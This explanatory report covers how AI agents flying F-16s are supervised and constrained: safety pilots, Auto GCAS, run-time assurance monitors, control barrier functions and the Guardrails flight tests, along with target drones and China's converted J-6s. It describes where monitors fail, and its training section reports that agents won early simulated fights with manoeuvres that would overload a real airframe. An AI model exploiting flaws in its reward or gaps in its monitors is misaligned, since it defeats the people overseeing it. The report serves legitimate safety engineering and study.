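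Better displays can help the crew notice a problem sooner. The most useful ones draw on information that does not come from the jet. If a ground radar shows the jet descending while the jet's altimeter shows level flight, the crew has reason to doubt the altimeter. The Range Commanders Council asks ranges to check that their own tracking, video and telemetry systems are good enough to support a decision to abort, return or terminate. Adding more alarms is less helpful, since people tend to ignore or switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

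The easiest remedy is to limit the operator's workload. A range can fly fewer jets at once, put a second person at the console or let the computer hold speed and height. It can also appoint a safety monitor with authority to stop the test, as the Council recommends, so that the decision does not depend on someone busy flying.

These measures make it more likely that a person will notice a fault and respond correctly, and the Air Force's crews already benefit from several of them. But they do little about failures that no command can correct or that leave only a few seconds to respond.

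### When a supervisor is a real safeguard

The casualty calculation earlier in this section left out the person who sends the termination command. Suppose the safety staff recognise the danger and act in time on 95 of every 100 occasions, and the system then works 99 times in 100. Termination would then succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Over the same countryside, the expected casualties would rise from 0.00005 to about 0.0003, three times the public limit.

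Making the hardware ten times more reliable, so that it works 999 times in 1,000, only lowers the figure to about 0.00025. If the staff acted in time 99 times in 100 with the original hardware, the figure would fall to about 0.0001. The 95 per cent rate for staff is invented, but similar rates lead to the same conclusion. A better explosive charge adds little when people are the least reliable part of the chain. A range that assumes its staff will always act in time will overestimate its safety.

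A ground supervisor is an effective safeguard when each step of an intervention is likely to work. The supervisor needs information that the fault has not corrupted, enough time to act on it, the authority to act without waiting for permission, and a command that will still reach a working device. A range can test most of this by simulating failures without warning the crew and timing the response.

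A QF-16 at 20,000 feet over a cleared stretch of the Gulf comes close to meeting these conditions. Its ground operators and the safety officer can see where it is going, usually have minutes to act, and have two ways to bring it down. If the jet has just left the runway with a bad sensor, the same people supervise it in name only for the first few seconds. Closing Highway 98 beforehand protects drivers during that time.

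## AI agents flying F-16s with a pilot ready to take over

A QF-16's controllers decide where the jet goes, and its computers carry out the decision. In a newer group of American F-16s, an AI agent decides instead. It receives data on the jet's motion and the positions of other aircraft, then chooses a turn or a climb without waiting for anyone's approval. A pilot in the cockpit supervises the agent and can switch it off and fly by hand.

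One of these jets is the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The other six are F-16Cs that the Air Force has modified at Eglin under a programme called VENOM. None of the seven is a retired jet converted into a target. According to The Aviationist's *Last F-16 Set for VENOM Autonomous Aircraft Modification Arrives at Eglin* (2025), the VENOM jets will always have a pilot on board, unlike the QF-16.

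An earlier plan was closer to the QF-16. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, proposed making an F-16 "totally unmanned" and pairing it with an F-35 as a wingman. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted such a wingman to handle all basic flying without a ground station or constant direction from the lead pilot, according to *The Pentagon Wants Autonomous Fighter Jets to Join the F-35 in Combat* (Dillow, 2016). The Air Force is now buying purpose-built uncrewed fighters as wingmen and using F-16s to develop the software.

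### From Have Raider to the first AI dogfights

The Have Raider trials tested parts of the wingman idea, with an experimental F-16 standing in for the uncrewed aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2017) describes two rounds. In the first, the jet flew in formation with a lead aircraft, broke away to carry out a ground attack and rejoined its leader. In the second, over two weeks at Edwards, it planned its own strike missions and adjusted to new threats, equipment failures, departures from its route and lost communications.

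Have Raider did not depend on machine learning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) compares it with a proposed test of an AI agent and notes that Have Raider's software for rejoining the leader used conventional control theory. Lockheed Martin credited automatic collision avoidance with keeping the aircraft safe as they flew together in Have Raider. In the proposed test, that system would only record when it would have acted, and the safety pilot would be mainly responsible for preventing a collision.

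The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, introduced machine learning through its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. ACE tested AI agents in dogfights, close-range fights in which each aircraft tries to get into position to shoot the other. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, making 12 flights in 16 days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Their opponents were all simulated. DARPA's agents fought at close range, while agents from a separate Air Force programme fought beyond visual range.

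The X-62A first dogfought a real aircraft in September 2023, though some reports give April 2024, which is when DARPA announced the flights. It started with defensive manoeuvres against a piloted F-16, then moved on to attacking and nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined closing speed, which would put them about 1.1 seconds apart.

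Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, declined to say who won the dogfight. He said its purpose was to show that testers could fly AI agents safely in air combat.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour while an AI agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a piloted F-16, at up to 5 g. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) reports about two dozen such flights since the previous September. He writes that some agents were already beating human pilots, but gives no scores. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that people would always oversee their use.

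### Dodging missiles and using real sensors

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that evade surface-to-air missiles. In this project, called Have Remy, a real jet manoeuvred to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the team picked at least five agents from dozens and tested them in about six flights that autumn.

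The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. A two-person crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent, and pressed "go". The crew took back control once the jet had escaped the missile, been hit, or exceeded its safety limits. An executive quoted in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) said the pilot "didn't have to do anything" when the warning came. This was true only of the manoeuvre, since the crew had already chosen the agent and decided when to start it.

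Most of the agents' manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, but some were not. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, recalled one agent's unusual left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, which left the crew floating out of their seats, and then dived.

The Have Remy team wanted to know whether AI behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and participants agreed that it did. The tests do not show how well AI can evade missiles. Some scenarios were impossible to survive, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points but no success rate.

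A further test in April 2026 used a real sensor instead of simulated target data. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 training jet, and an agent used the data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Using a real sensor makes the test harder because the sensor can lose the target or give the wrong position for it. The school also flew another company's agent that month and tested stricter automatic safety rules, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

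### The VENOM aircraft

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) extends this kind of testing from the single X-62A to six standard F-16s. The last of the six reached Eglin on 1 April 2025. Pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they still worked properly, and an AI agent first controlled one in July. DARPA (2026) announced the agent's first flight on 16 July.

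The VENOM Autonomy Kit connects to the F-16's flight controls and mission systems, including its sensors, without changing the jet's core software. DARPA has not explained the connection in detail. As with the QF-16, keeping the original software probably saves engineers from proving the jet's basic handling again. Both conversions needed an auto-throttle. The sensors matter more for VENOM because its agent has to know where other aircraft are to choose manoeuvres, while people on the ground keep track of them on a QF-16 mission.

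A single switch moves the jet between human and AI control. On the July flight, the test pilot took off, gave control to the agent and took it back to land, according to Aerospace America. Svan (2026) reports that the agent flew for most of the VENOM flight. In the QF-16, by contrast, computers handle takeoff and landing, and people choose most of what happens in between. The F-16C has one seat, so its pilot supervises alone, whereas the X-62A carries a second crew member.

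DARPA will now use the VENOM jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing software for groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. DARPA plans to test several agents in flight, first on one aircraft and then on several at once. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the agency will then transfer the software to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

When several jets fly together, each safety pilot has to watch the agent in their own jet and also anticipate what the agents in the other jets will do. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who took over AIR in the summer of 2026, still described the move to several aircraft as planned. There appears to be no public account of AI agents flying two or more VENOM jets together.

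### "In" or "on" the loop

DARPA calls the VENOM arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, calls it "human-in-the-loop". Inside Defense also uses "human-in-the-loop" for AIR's F-16s. The labels may differ partly because engineers also use "human-in-the-loop" loosely, for any test in which a person takes part.

The pilot is "on the loop" for steering, because the agent manoeuvres without approval while the pilot watches and can stop it. The agent cannot take control until the pilot hands it over, so the pilot is "in the loop" for starting it. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the VENOM test squadrons, described both roles in Brewer and King's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*, saying that the pilot can "start and stop specific algorithms".

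### How an agent learns to fly

Dogfighting agents learn their manoeuvres rather than following ones written out by engineers. Engineers mostly train them with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called a reward. At each time step, the agent receives the state of a simulated fight, such as the speeds and positions of the aircraft, and chooses an action. The simulator then calculates the new state and a reward. Over thousands or millions of repetitions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward.

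Hobbs and colleagues assume a common version of reinforcement learning with two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other estimates how much reward will follow. When an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes the agent more likely to choose it again in similar situations.

The agent's behaviour depends on what engineers include in the reward. Suppose a simulated kill earns the agent 100 points and coming within 1,000 feet of the opponent loses it 10. If coming that close raises the chance of a kill from 60 to 80 per cent, the agent gains 20 points on average and loses 10, so it learns to do it. A penalty of 50 points would teach it to keep its distance. These numbers are invented, but ACE's engineers met similar problems.

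Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that agents consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, which had no rules against overloading the airframe. Some of those wins may have relied on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real F-16. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights. Later, test pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Its developers added a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the companies in ACE.

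Shield AI tested its agents in detailed simulations, then connected the software to real aircraft hardware before flying it under supervision. It expected an agent to score a kill in more than 90 per cent of its offensive matches and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. For VENOM, engineers could run one combat scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* also describes a plan to use an F-16 simulator to check that no command from the software could harm the aircraft or the pilot.

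Even a good simulator does not match the real jet exactly. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions differences between the simulation and the first flights but does not list them. They probably include gusts, the changing weight of fuel, sensor errors and small delays in the controls. An agent trained with instant controls may overcorrect when the real ones respond a fraction of a second late.

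The Have Remy engineers prepared the agent for differences between the simulated and real jets by randomly varying the simulation. If the simulated jet responds slightly faster in some runs and slower in others, the agent cannot rely on one exact value, and the real jet is more likely to fall within the range it has trained on. This method does not prepare the agent for differences that the engineers did not think to include.

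Engineers use recordings from each flight to improve the simulator and the agent, sometimes within hours. During ACE they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. This let them correct faults quickly, but it also made a safe flight with one version weaker evidence that the next version was safe.

The Air Force could accept such rapid changes because the X-62A has safeguards that do not depend on the agent. The aircraft limits experiments to a narrower range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle and automatically disconnects the experimental software at the edge of that range, which leaves the pilot some room to recover.

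### When the safety pilot has to step in

Pilots call stopping a test run a "knock-it-off", and test rules set limits at which the crew must do so. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

At the altitude limit, a pilot in a fast 45-degree dive still has about 17 seconds to recover. The limit on distance between jets leaves far less time, because two jets on a collision course at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover their last 1,000 feet in about 0.6 seconds. The pilot has to judge whether the jets will pass safely well before they are that close.

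Copp reports that the two aircraft flew within 1,000 feet of each other on Kendall's flight. That would have broken the separation limit if the same rule applied and the figure was exact, but a round number in a news story is weak evidence of a violation.

Other rules make the flight easier to supervise. For their proposed test, Hobbs and colleagues assumed daylight, good weather, fixed upper and lower altitude limits, and no other traffic nearby except a chase aircraft. If another aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take control until it moved away. In these conditions, the pilot can look outside and check the software against what they see.

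It is harder to write a rule for a manoeuvre that is strange but safe. Taking over every time an agent did something unfamiliar would ruin the test, but a pilot who waited to see what happened might not have enough time to recover. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that agents will sometimes fly differently from people. He considered an agent trustworthy if it achieved its objectives while following the established norms for safe flying. By that standard, the odd left turn in Have Remy was acceptable if the jet stayed within its limits.

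### How often pilots have taken over

There are no emergency takeovers in the published accounts of ACE. Kohler reports that pilots never used the safety switch during the September 2023 dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control in the flights leading up to the dogfights. For Have Remy, nobody has published how many runs ended because the jet exceeded a safety limit. Shield AI calls "near-zero safety violations" a priority but gives no count, and no figures for VENOM appear to be public.

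ACE's record is encouraging, but it covers only 21 flights. If pilots needed to take over on 13 per cent of flights, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no takeovers in 21. The agents may also have flown unsafely at times without the pilot having to switch them off, because the X-62A's automatic protection could have disconnected them first. The Air Force has not said how often the protection did so.

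### A pilot on board or a controller on the ground

A safety pilot and a ground controller can both supervise the steering and intervene, but they can notice and do different things.

| | Safety pilot in an AI-controlled F-16 | Ground controller of an empty QF-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Looks outside, feels acceleration and vibration, hears the engine | Reads instruments and a map, with no live video |
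| Delay | Needs time to notice and react | Also needs the command link to work |
| Authority | Can disconnect the agent and fly by hand | Can send commands or have the jet destroyed |
| Personal risk | Could die in a crash | Is usually far from the crash |

The safety pilot's biggest advantage is a second source of information, because the view outside can reveal a faulty sensor, as it could for the QF-4's safety pilots. But physical sensations can also mislead a pilot, and Matthew LaCourse was disoriented before the fatal F-16 crash in 2014.

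The agent's manoeuvres can also make supervision physically difficult. At 5 g, the pilot's arm feels five times its normal weight, and Have Remy's crew floated when an agent pushed the nose over. VENOM's engineers therefore have to keep the agent within limits that a pilot's body can tolerate, so testers cannot try everything an empty jet could do.

A safety pilot can take over without consulting anyone, which suits a dogfight better than relying on a chain of command on the ground. If the pilot cannot regain control, the remaining option is to eject, which may save the pilot but does not protect people below. With an empty QF-16 over the sea, the range has a more dependable last resort because it can blow up the aircraft, which it would not normally do with someone inside.

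Because safety pilots are in danger themselves, they have a strong reason to stay alert and intervene early, but a nervous pilot may also interrupt a harmless manoeuvre. ACE's researchers tried to measure how much pilots trusted the agent by recording their physiological responses in L-29 training jets while they worked on other tasks.

Once DARPA moves AIR's software to an uncrewed aircraft, no pilot will be on board to switch it off and fly home. Human pilots handled the takeoffs in Have Remy and on VENOM's first AI flight, so those tests provide no evidence that the agents could manage a faulty sensor eight seconds after takeoff.

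## Automatic limits that override the pilot or the AI

A safety pilot can protect an AI-controlled F-16 only while conscious, and a hard turn can make a pilot pass out. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, with growing alarm. At about the time of the third call, software on the student's jet rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

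The instructor had seen the problem and knew the remedy, but could not move the other jet's controls.

The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began using on F-16s in autumn 2014. It is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, checkable system monitors a pilot or AI agent in flight and overrides unsafe commands. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

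### Acting later than a pilot would

Auto GCAS uses the jet's position and motion to predict the path it would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled 5 g, then compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the software carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the terrain.

The height that such a recovery needs can be estimated with a standard formula:

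height lost = (speed² ÷ gravity) × ln[(n − cos dive angle) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here n is the pull in g, and ln is the natural logarithm. A jet that pulls 5 g to recover from a 45-degree dive at 500 knots loses about 1,600 feet. The formula leaves out the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull, so the actual loss is greater.

If the software started the recovery much earlier, it would interrupt manoeuvres that pilots had under control. To find out how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery became impossible, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. In the example dive, the aircraft descends about 900 feet in 1.5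 seconds, so the system would act no higher than about 2,500 feet above the ground, not counting the extra height needed for the buffer and the roll.

The designers' priorities were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, in that order. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the jet is too slow to pull up safely. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying or switch the system off. These exceptions leave some crashes unprevented, but pilots may switch off a system that interferes too much, and then it can't prevent any.

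A conscious pilot is "on the loop" during an automatic recovery because they can still override it. The student was unconscious and could not override the recovery, which left them "out of the loop".

### How many pilots it has saved

The highest official count of pilots and aircraft saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Hobbs and Li gave these figures in 2023, and an undated Lockheed Martin page lists the same ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. An earlier article from the laboratory listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. No newer official total appears to be public. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still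 expanding and upgrading the system on F-16s, but gives no new count.

The totals differ partly because the pages date from different times, but people also disagree about what counts as a save. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three automatic activations on F-22s between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin's developers considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. The F-16 figures are more believable because the software activates late, when a pilot who was going to recover unaided would normally have done so already.

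Flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounts for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The system that prevents these crashes went through far more testing than most of the technology in this field. Air Combat Command reports that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, without a failure, by the autumn of 2010. Even so, AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, not all of them.

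Other aircraft are getting similar protection. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel had signed a contract for a system that can take control of its F-16s if the pilot passes out. The first American installation covered only F-16s with digital flight control computers, so it excluded the older analogue jets that Boeing turned into QF-16s.

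### Run-time assurance step by step

The same design can supervise an AI agent. In general, it works like this:

1. The primary controller, which may be a pilot or an AI agent, proposes a command, such as a roll to the left.
2. A monitor uses the jet's measured position and motion to predict whether the command would take it outside a safe set of conditions.
3. If the jet would stay safe, the command goes through unchanged.
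4. If not, a backup controller takes over, or a filter changes the command just enough to keep the jet safe.
5. Once the danger has passed, the primary controller gets full control back.

The safe set is smaller than the set of conditions that break no rule yet, because some of those conditions make a violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot brake in time. Likewise, a jet 1,000 feet up in the 45-degree dive described above is still flying, but a 5 g pull-out needs 1,600 feet of altitude. The monitor therefore has to act while recovery is still possible.

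This arrangement is attractive for AI because engineers have to prove that the monitor and backup work whatever the agent commands, rather than that the agent always behaves well. They can also rewrite the agent, as they often did during DARPA's dogfight tests, without changing the monitor. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a controller that is already reasonably safe, not excuse a bad one.

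An automatic limit can either switch to a backup or adjust the command. Auto GCAS switches to a single manoeuvre, which is easy to test and familiar to pilots but interrupts whatever the pilot was doing. A system that switches back and forth near a limit can also make the controls jerk. A filter that adjusts commands is smoother and lets the mission continue, but it needs more mathematics.

### The mathematics of a safety limit

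Many filters use a control barrier function. Engineers choose a quantity, h, that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The number α (alpha) sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit. For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor. Suppose α is 0.1 per second:

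| Height above the floor | Fastest descent allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 100 feet per second |
| 200 feet | 20 feet per second |
| 0 feet | None |

A pilot who descends as fast as the rule allows takes about 16 seconds to go from 1,000 feet above the floor to 200. The descent keeps slowing after that, and in theory the jet never reaches the floor. If the jet does end up 100 feet below the floor, h is negative and the rule requires a climb of at least 10 feet per second.

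When the pilot or agent gives an unsafe command, the filter typically replaces it with the closest permitted one. For example, a command to descend at 150 feet per second from 1,000 feet above the altitude floor becomes a descent at 100 feet per second.

Choosing α involves a compromise. At 0.1 per second, the filter would allow the 45-degree dive's descent rate of 600 feet per second only at 6,000 feet or more above the floor, which is far more cautious than Auto GCAS. Raising α to 0.5 would permit a descent of 500 feet per second at 1,000 feet, but following the rule from there would take an upward acceleration of about 7.8 g on top of the 1 g of level flight, for a total close to the F-16's 9 g limit.

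### Why a real aircraft needs more

Under the simple rule, the filter sets the rate of descent directly, but no control on an aircraft does that. Pulling the stick changes the jet's pitch, which changes its path and only then its height. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of handling this indirect control.

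One of them applies the rule twice. Engineers define a second quantity, α × h plus the rate of change of h, and require it to obey the same condition. With α still 0.1, the simple rule lets a jet 1,000 feet above the floor descend at 80 feet per second, with 20 feet per second to spare. The second rule also requires the jet to accelerate upwards by at least 6 feet per second every second, or about 0.2 g, so it starts levelling off before it reaches the simple rule's limit.

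Turning away from something is harder because an aircraft has to roll before it can turn. Molnar and colleagues found that engineers must construct the function carefully if the filter is to use roll as well as pitch and speed.

A filter may also calculate a correction that the jet cannot perform. Engineers can cap the command at what the jet can do, but then the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Two jets can also get closer even when one of them maneuvers correctly, so the filter needs data on the other's motion. Molnar and colleagues tested their filters only in simulation, where they adjusted the settings to keep the commands within reasonable bounds.

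### The Guardrails flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights of the X-62A at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as the researchers know, these were the first flight tests of such limits on a full-size aeroplane. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits, which software called Guardrails was meant to prevent.

Guardrails avoids some of the difficulties with the simple rule by always keeping an escape manoeuvre ready. It predicts what would happen if the jet immediately began a level 180-degree turn, and finds the point on that path where the jet would come closest to a limit. The margin at that point determines how much control the pilot keeps:

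command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ (lambda) is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin disappears. If the pilot asks for 0.5 g, the escape turn needs 2 g and λ is 0.6, the jet receives a command for 1.4 g. The pilot feels a gradually stronger correction instead of a sudden takeover.

The tests covered three kinds of limit, separately and in combination. Guardrails kept g commands between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand more. It also enforced an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. The third limit was a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates. The pilot flew straight at it, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, and the software cancelled most of each attempt.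 In one test, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break a combination of all three limits.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits in the results they present, but it exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails capped the commanded pull, but the jet slightly overshot the command, which the simplified aircraft model did not predict. An extra margin would solve this. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, because control switched rapidly between the pilot and the escape manoeuvre. A stronger correction would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

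The results are more convincing than those from ordinary flights would have been because a pilot deliberately tried to defeat the filter. The evidence is still much thinner than the 1,670 recoveries behind Auto GCAS. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind, and the tests did not include avoiding other aircraft. No AI agent flew in the tests either. In principle the filter works the same way whatever the source of a command, but an agent might produce rapid or unusual sequences of commands that a pilot would not think to try. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so tests by an independent team would be valuable.

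### A hazard analysis that keeps the pilot

Engineers planning to let a neural network fly a jet within automatic limits still wanted a person on board. Hobbs and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a network would fly a jet into formation with a piloted leader. They listed the signals passing between the people, computers and aircraft, and asked what would happen if each one was missing, came in the wrong situation, came too early or late, or lasted too long or not long enough.

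Hobbs and colleagues' design has three layers of protection. The first is run-time assurance software that adjusts the network's commands to keep the jet away from the leader and inside a geofence. The second, already built into test aircraft such as the X-62A, is an automatic disconnection system that monitors speed, g, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and other quantities. The third is the safety pilot, whom they call "the last line of safety".

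The pilot has to watch for several problems that the software does not prevent. Within 500 feet of the leader, for example, the jet should stay at or below the leader's altitude so that the pilot can see the other aircraft. It should also stay out of the turbulent air behind the leader's engine. Hobbs and colleagues did not make these strict limits, because a brief violation may be harmless while a long one is dangerous. They let the pilot decide when to step in, and required that the pilot be told the software does not prevent these violations.

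If the run-time assurance software fails or cannot find a safe command, it sends an error signal and control switches to the pilot. The analysis lists loss of satellite navigation, sensors or data among the possible causes of an accident, along with a pilot who is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Handing control to an unconscious pilot would not help, just as the instructor's radio calls did not help in 2016.

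A hazard analysis shows what engineers need to guard against but does not show how often it will happen. The final step of the design analyzed here is to give control to the pilot, so an aircraft with nobody on board needs a replacement for that step. The replacement could be a second computer, a stored routine such as circling, a ground controller or the flight termination system.

### What the limits cannot cover

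A monitor relies on measurements, so false data like those that crashed a QF-4 on takeoff in July 2013 could mislead it too. To guard against this, the Auto GCAS software checks that incoming data are plausible and does not start a recovery if it detects a failure in a system it depends on. That is sensible when a pilot is aboard to keep flying, but an empty jet would lose its protection just when it needed it. A sensor that is wrong but plausible may also pass the check.

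Damage can make the prediction wrong even when every sensor works. In the 45-degree dive, a healthy jet pulling 5 g needs about 1,600 feet to recover. If a missile had damaged the tail so that the jet could pull only 3 g, it would need about 3,000 feet. A monitor still set for 5 g would start the recovery too late, and the jet would hit the ground. Software could test how a damaged jet responds and update its estimate, but the test takes time and height.

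Limits can also conflict. Suppose the same jet is 1,800 feet above an altitude floor and must not exceed 4 g. At 4 g it needs about 2,100 feet to level off, so it will break one limit or the other. Good monitoring should prevent this, but a fault or a sudden change to the permitted area could still cause it. The right choice depends on what the limits are for. If the floor is only a line set for a test, the jet can cross it, but if the floor is the ground, the jet should exceed 4 g. Engineers can program priorities for the conflicts they foresee.

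An aircraft can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. A filter that prevents collisions does not prevent an agent from following the wrong aircraft, abandoning its leader or wasting its fuel. Engineers could add a rule for each mistake they think of, but each new rule makes the monitor harder to check, and the main reason to have a monitor is that it is simple enough to check.

### Which human tasks they could take over

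The table compares these limits with the safety tasks that pilots, ground controllers and range staff perform now. The judgements in the second column are inferences from the tests and analyses above.

| Human task | Could automatic limits do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling out of a dive | Yes | Auto GCAS already does it in service |
| Staying inside the test area | Yes, if the position data are right | Guardrails did it on the X-62A |
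| Keeping g within safe limits | Yes, with a margin | Guardrails overshot only slightly |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Probably, if their positions are known | Guardrails has not yet done it in flight |
| Noticing a faulty sensor | Partly | It takes a second source of information |
| Judging whether a damaged jet can fly home | Only for damage that engineers have modelled | The backup may assume a healthy jet |
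| Choosing between conflicting limits | Only for conflicts foreseen in advance | The right priority depends on the situation |
| Dealing with boats and answering for the decision to continue | No | These involve other people and legal responsibility |

Automatic limits are best at the tasks that least suit a ground controller, because those tasks require a correct response within seconds.

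## Converted jets built for one-way attack

The QF-16 and the AI-controlled F-16s are meant to land again, and much of their supervisors' work is getting them home or, if that fails, bringing them down somewhere empty. China's J-6W is apparently meant to fly into a target, so its operators may have to do most of their safety work before takeoff. How much they can do after takeoff depends on the control system, which China has not described.

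### The jet at Changchun

China first publicly displayed a converted J-6 on 16 September 2025, three days before the Changchun Air Show opened, according to Army Recognition's *Alert* (2025). A close-up photograph in The Aviationist's *China’s Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025) shows no headrest in the cockpit, which suggests that the pilot's seat has been removed.

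An information board beside the jet listed the changes, and by78 and BillRamengod give an English translation in *Chinese MALE, HALE (and rotary, small, suicide) UAV/UCAV thread*, a defence forum discussion. Engineers had removed the guns, external fuel tanks and ejection seat, and added an autopilot, an automatic flight control system, extra pylons (mounts under the wings) and a navigation system that uses the terrain. The conversion first flew in 1995 and, according to the board, could be used as an attack aircraft or a training target. The translation mentions no radio link or ground station.

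Translations differ on the navigation system. The forum version uses the term "terrain-following", which normally means holding a steady height above the ground. Lague, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, uses "terrain matching", in which a computer works out the aircraft's position by comparing the heights it measures below with a stored map. Terrain matching would work without satellite signals or help from a controller, but only over land, because the sea has no hills to compare with the map.

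### What satellite images can show

The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, launched its China Airpower Tracker on 25 February 2026 (Mitchell Institute, 2026). J. Michael Dahm, a former US naval intelligence officer, compiled the data from open sources and commercial satellite images. He identified J-6s at six bases near the Taiwan Strait, five in Fujian Province and one in Guangdong. Lague describes lines of stubby, swept-winged aircraft that match the J-6's shape. The tracker's map shows where aircraft normally operate rather than a live count, and aircraft move to other bases during exercises and operations, according to the institute's *Mapping Airpower Capabilities*.

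Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research body, has published a separate analysis, *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026). It examines a July 2022 image of Longtian, one of the Fujian bases, showing J-6s parked alongside modern J-16 fighters. Air forces usually keep one type of aircraft at a forward base to simplify maintenance and training. Aita infers that the old jets have a different mission from the new ones, probably one-way attack, but calls this "only one hypothesis".

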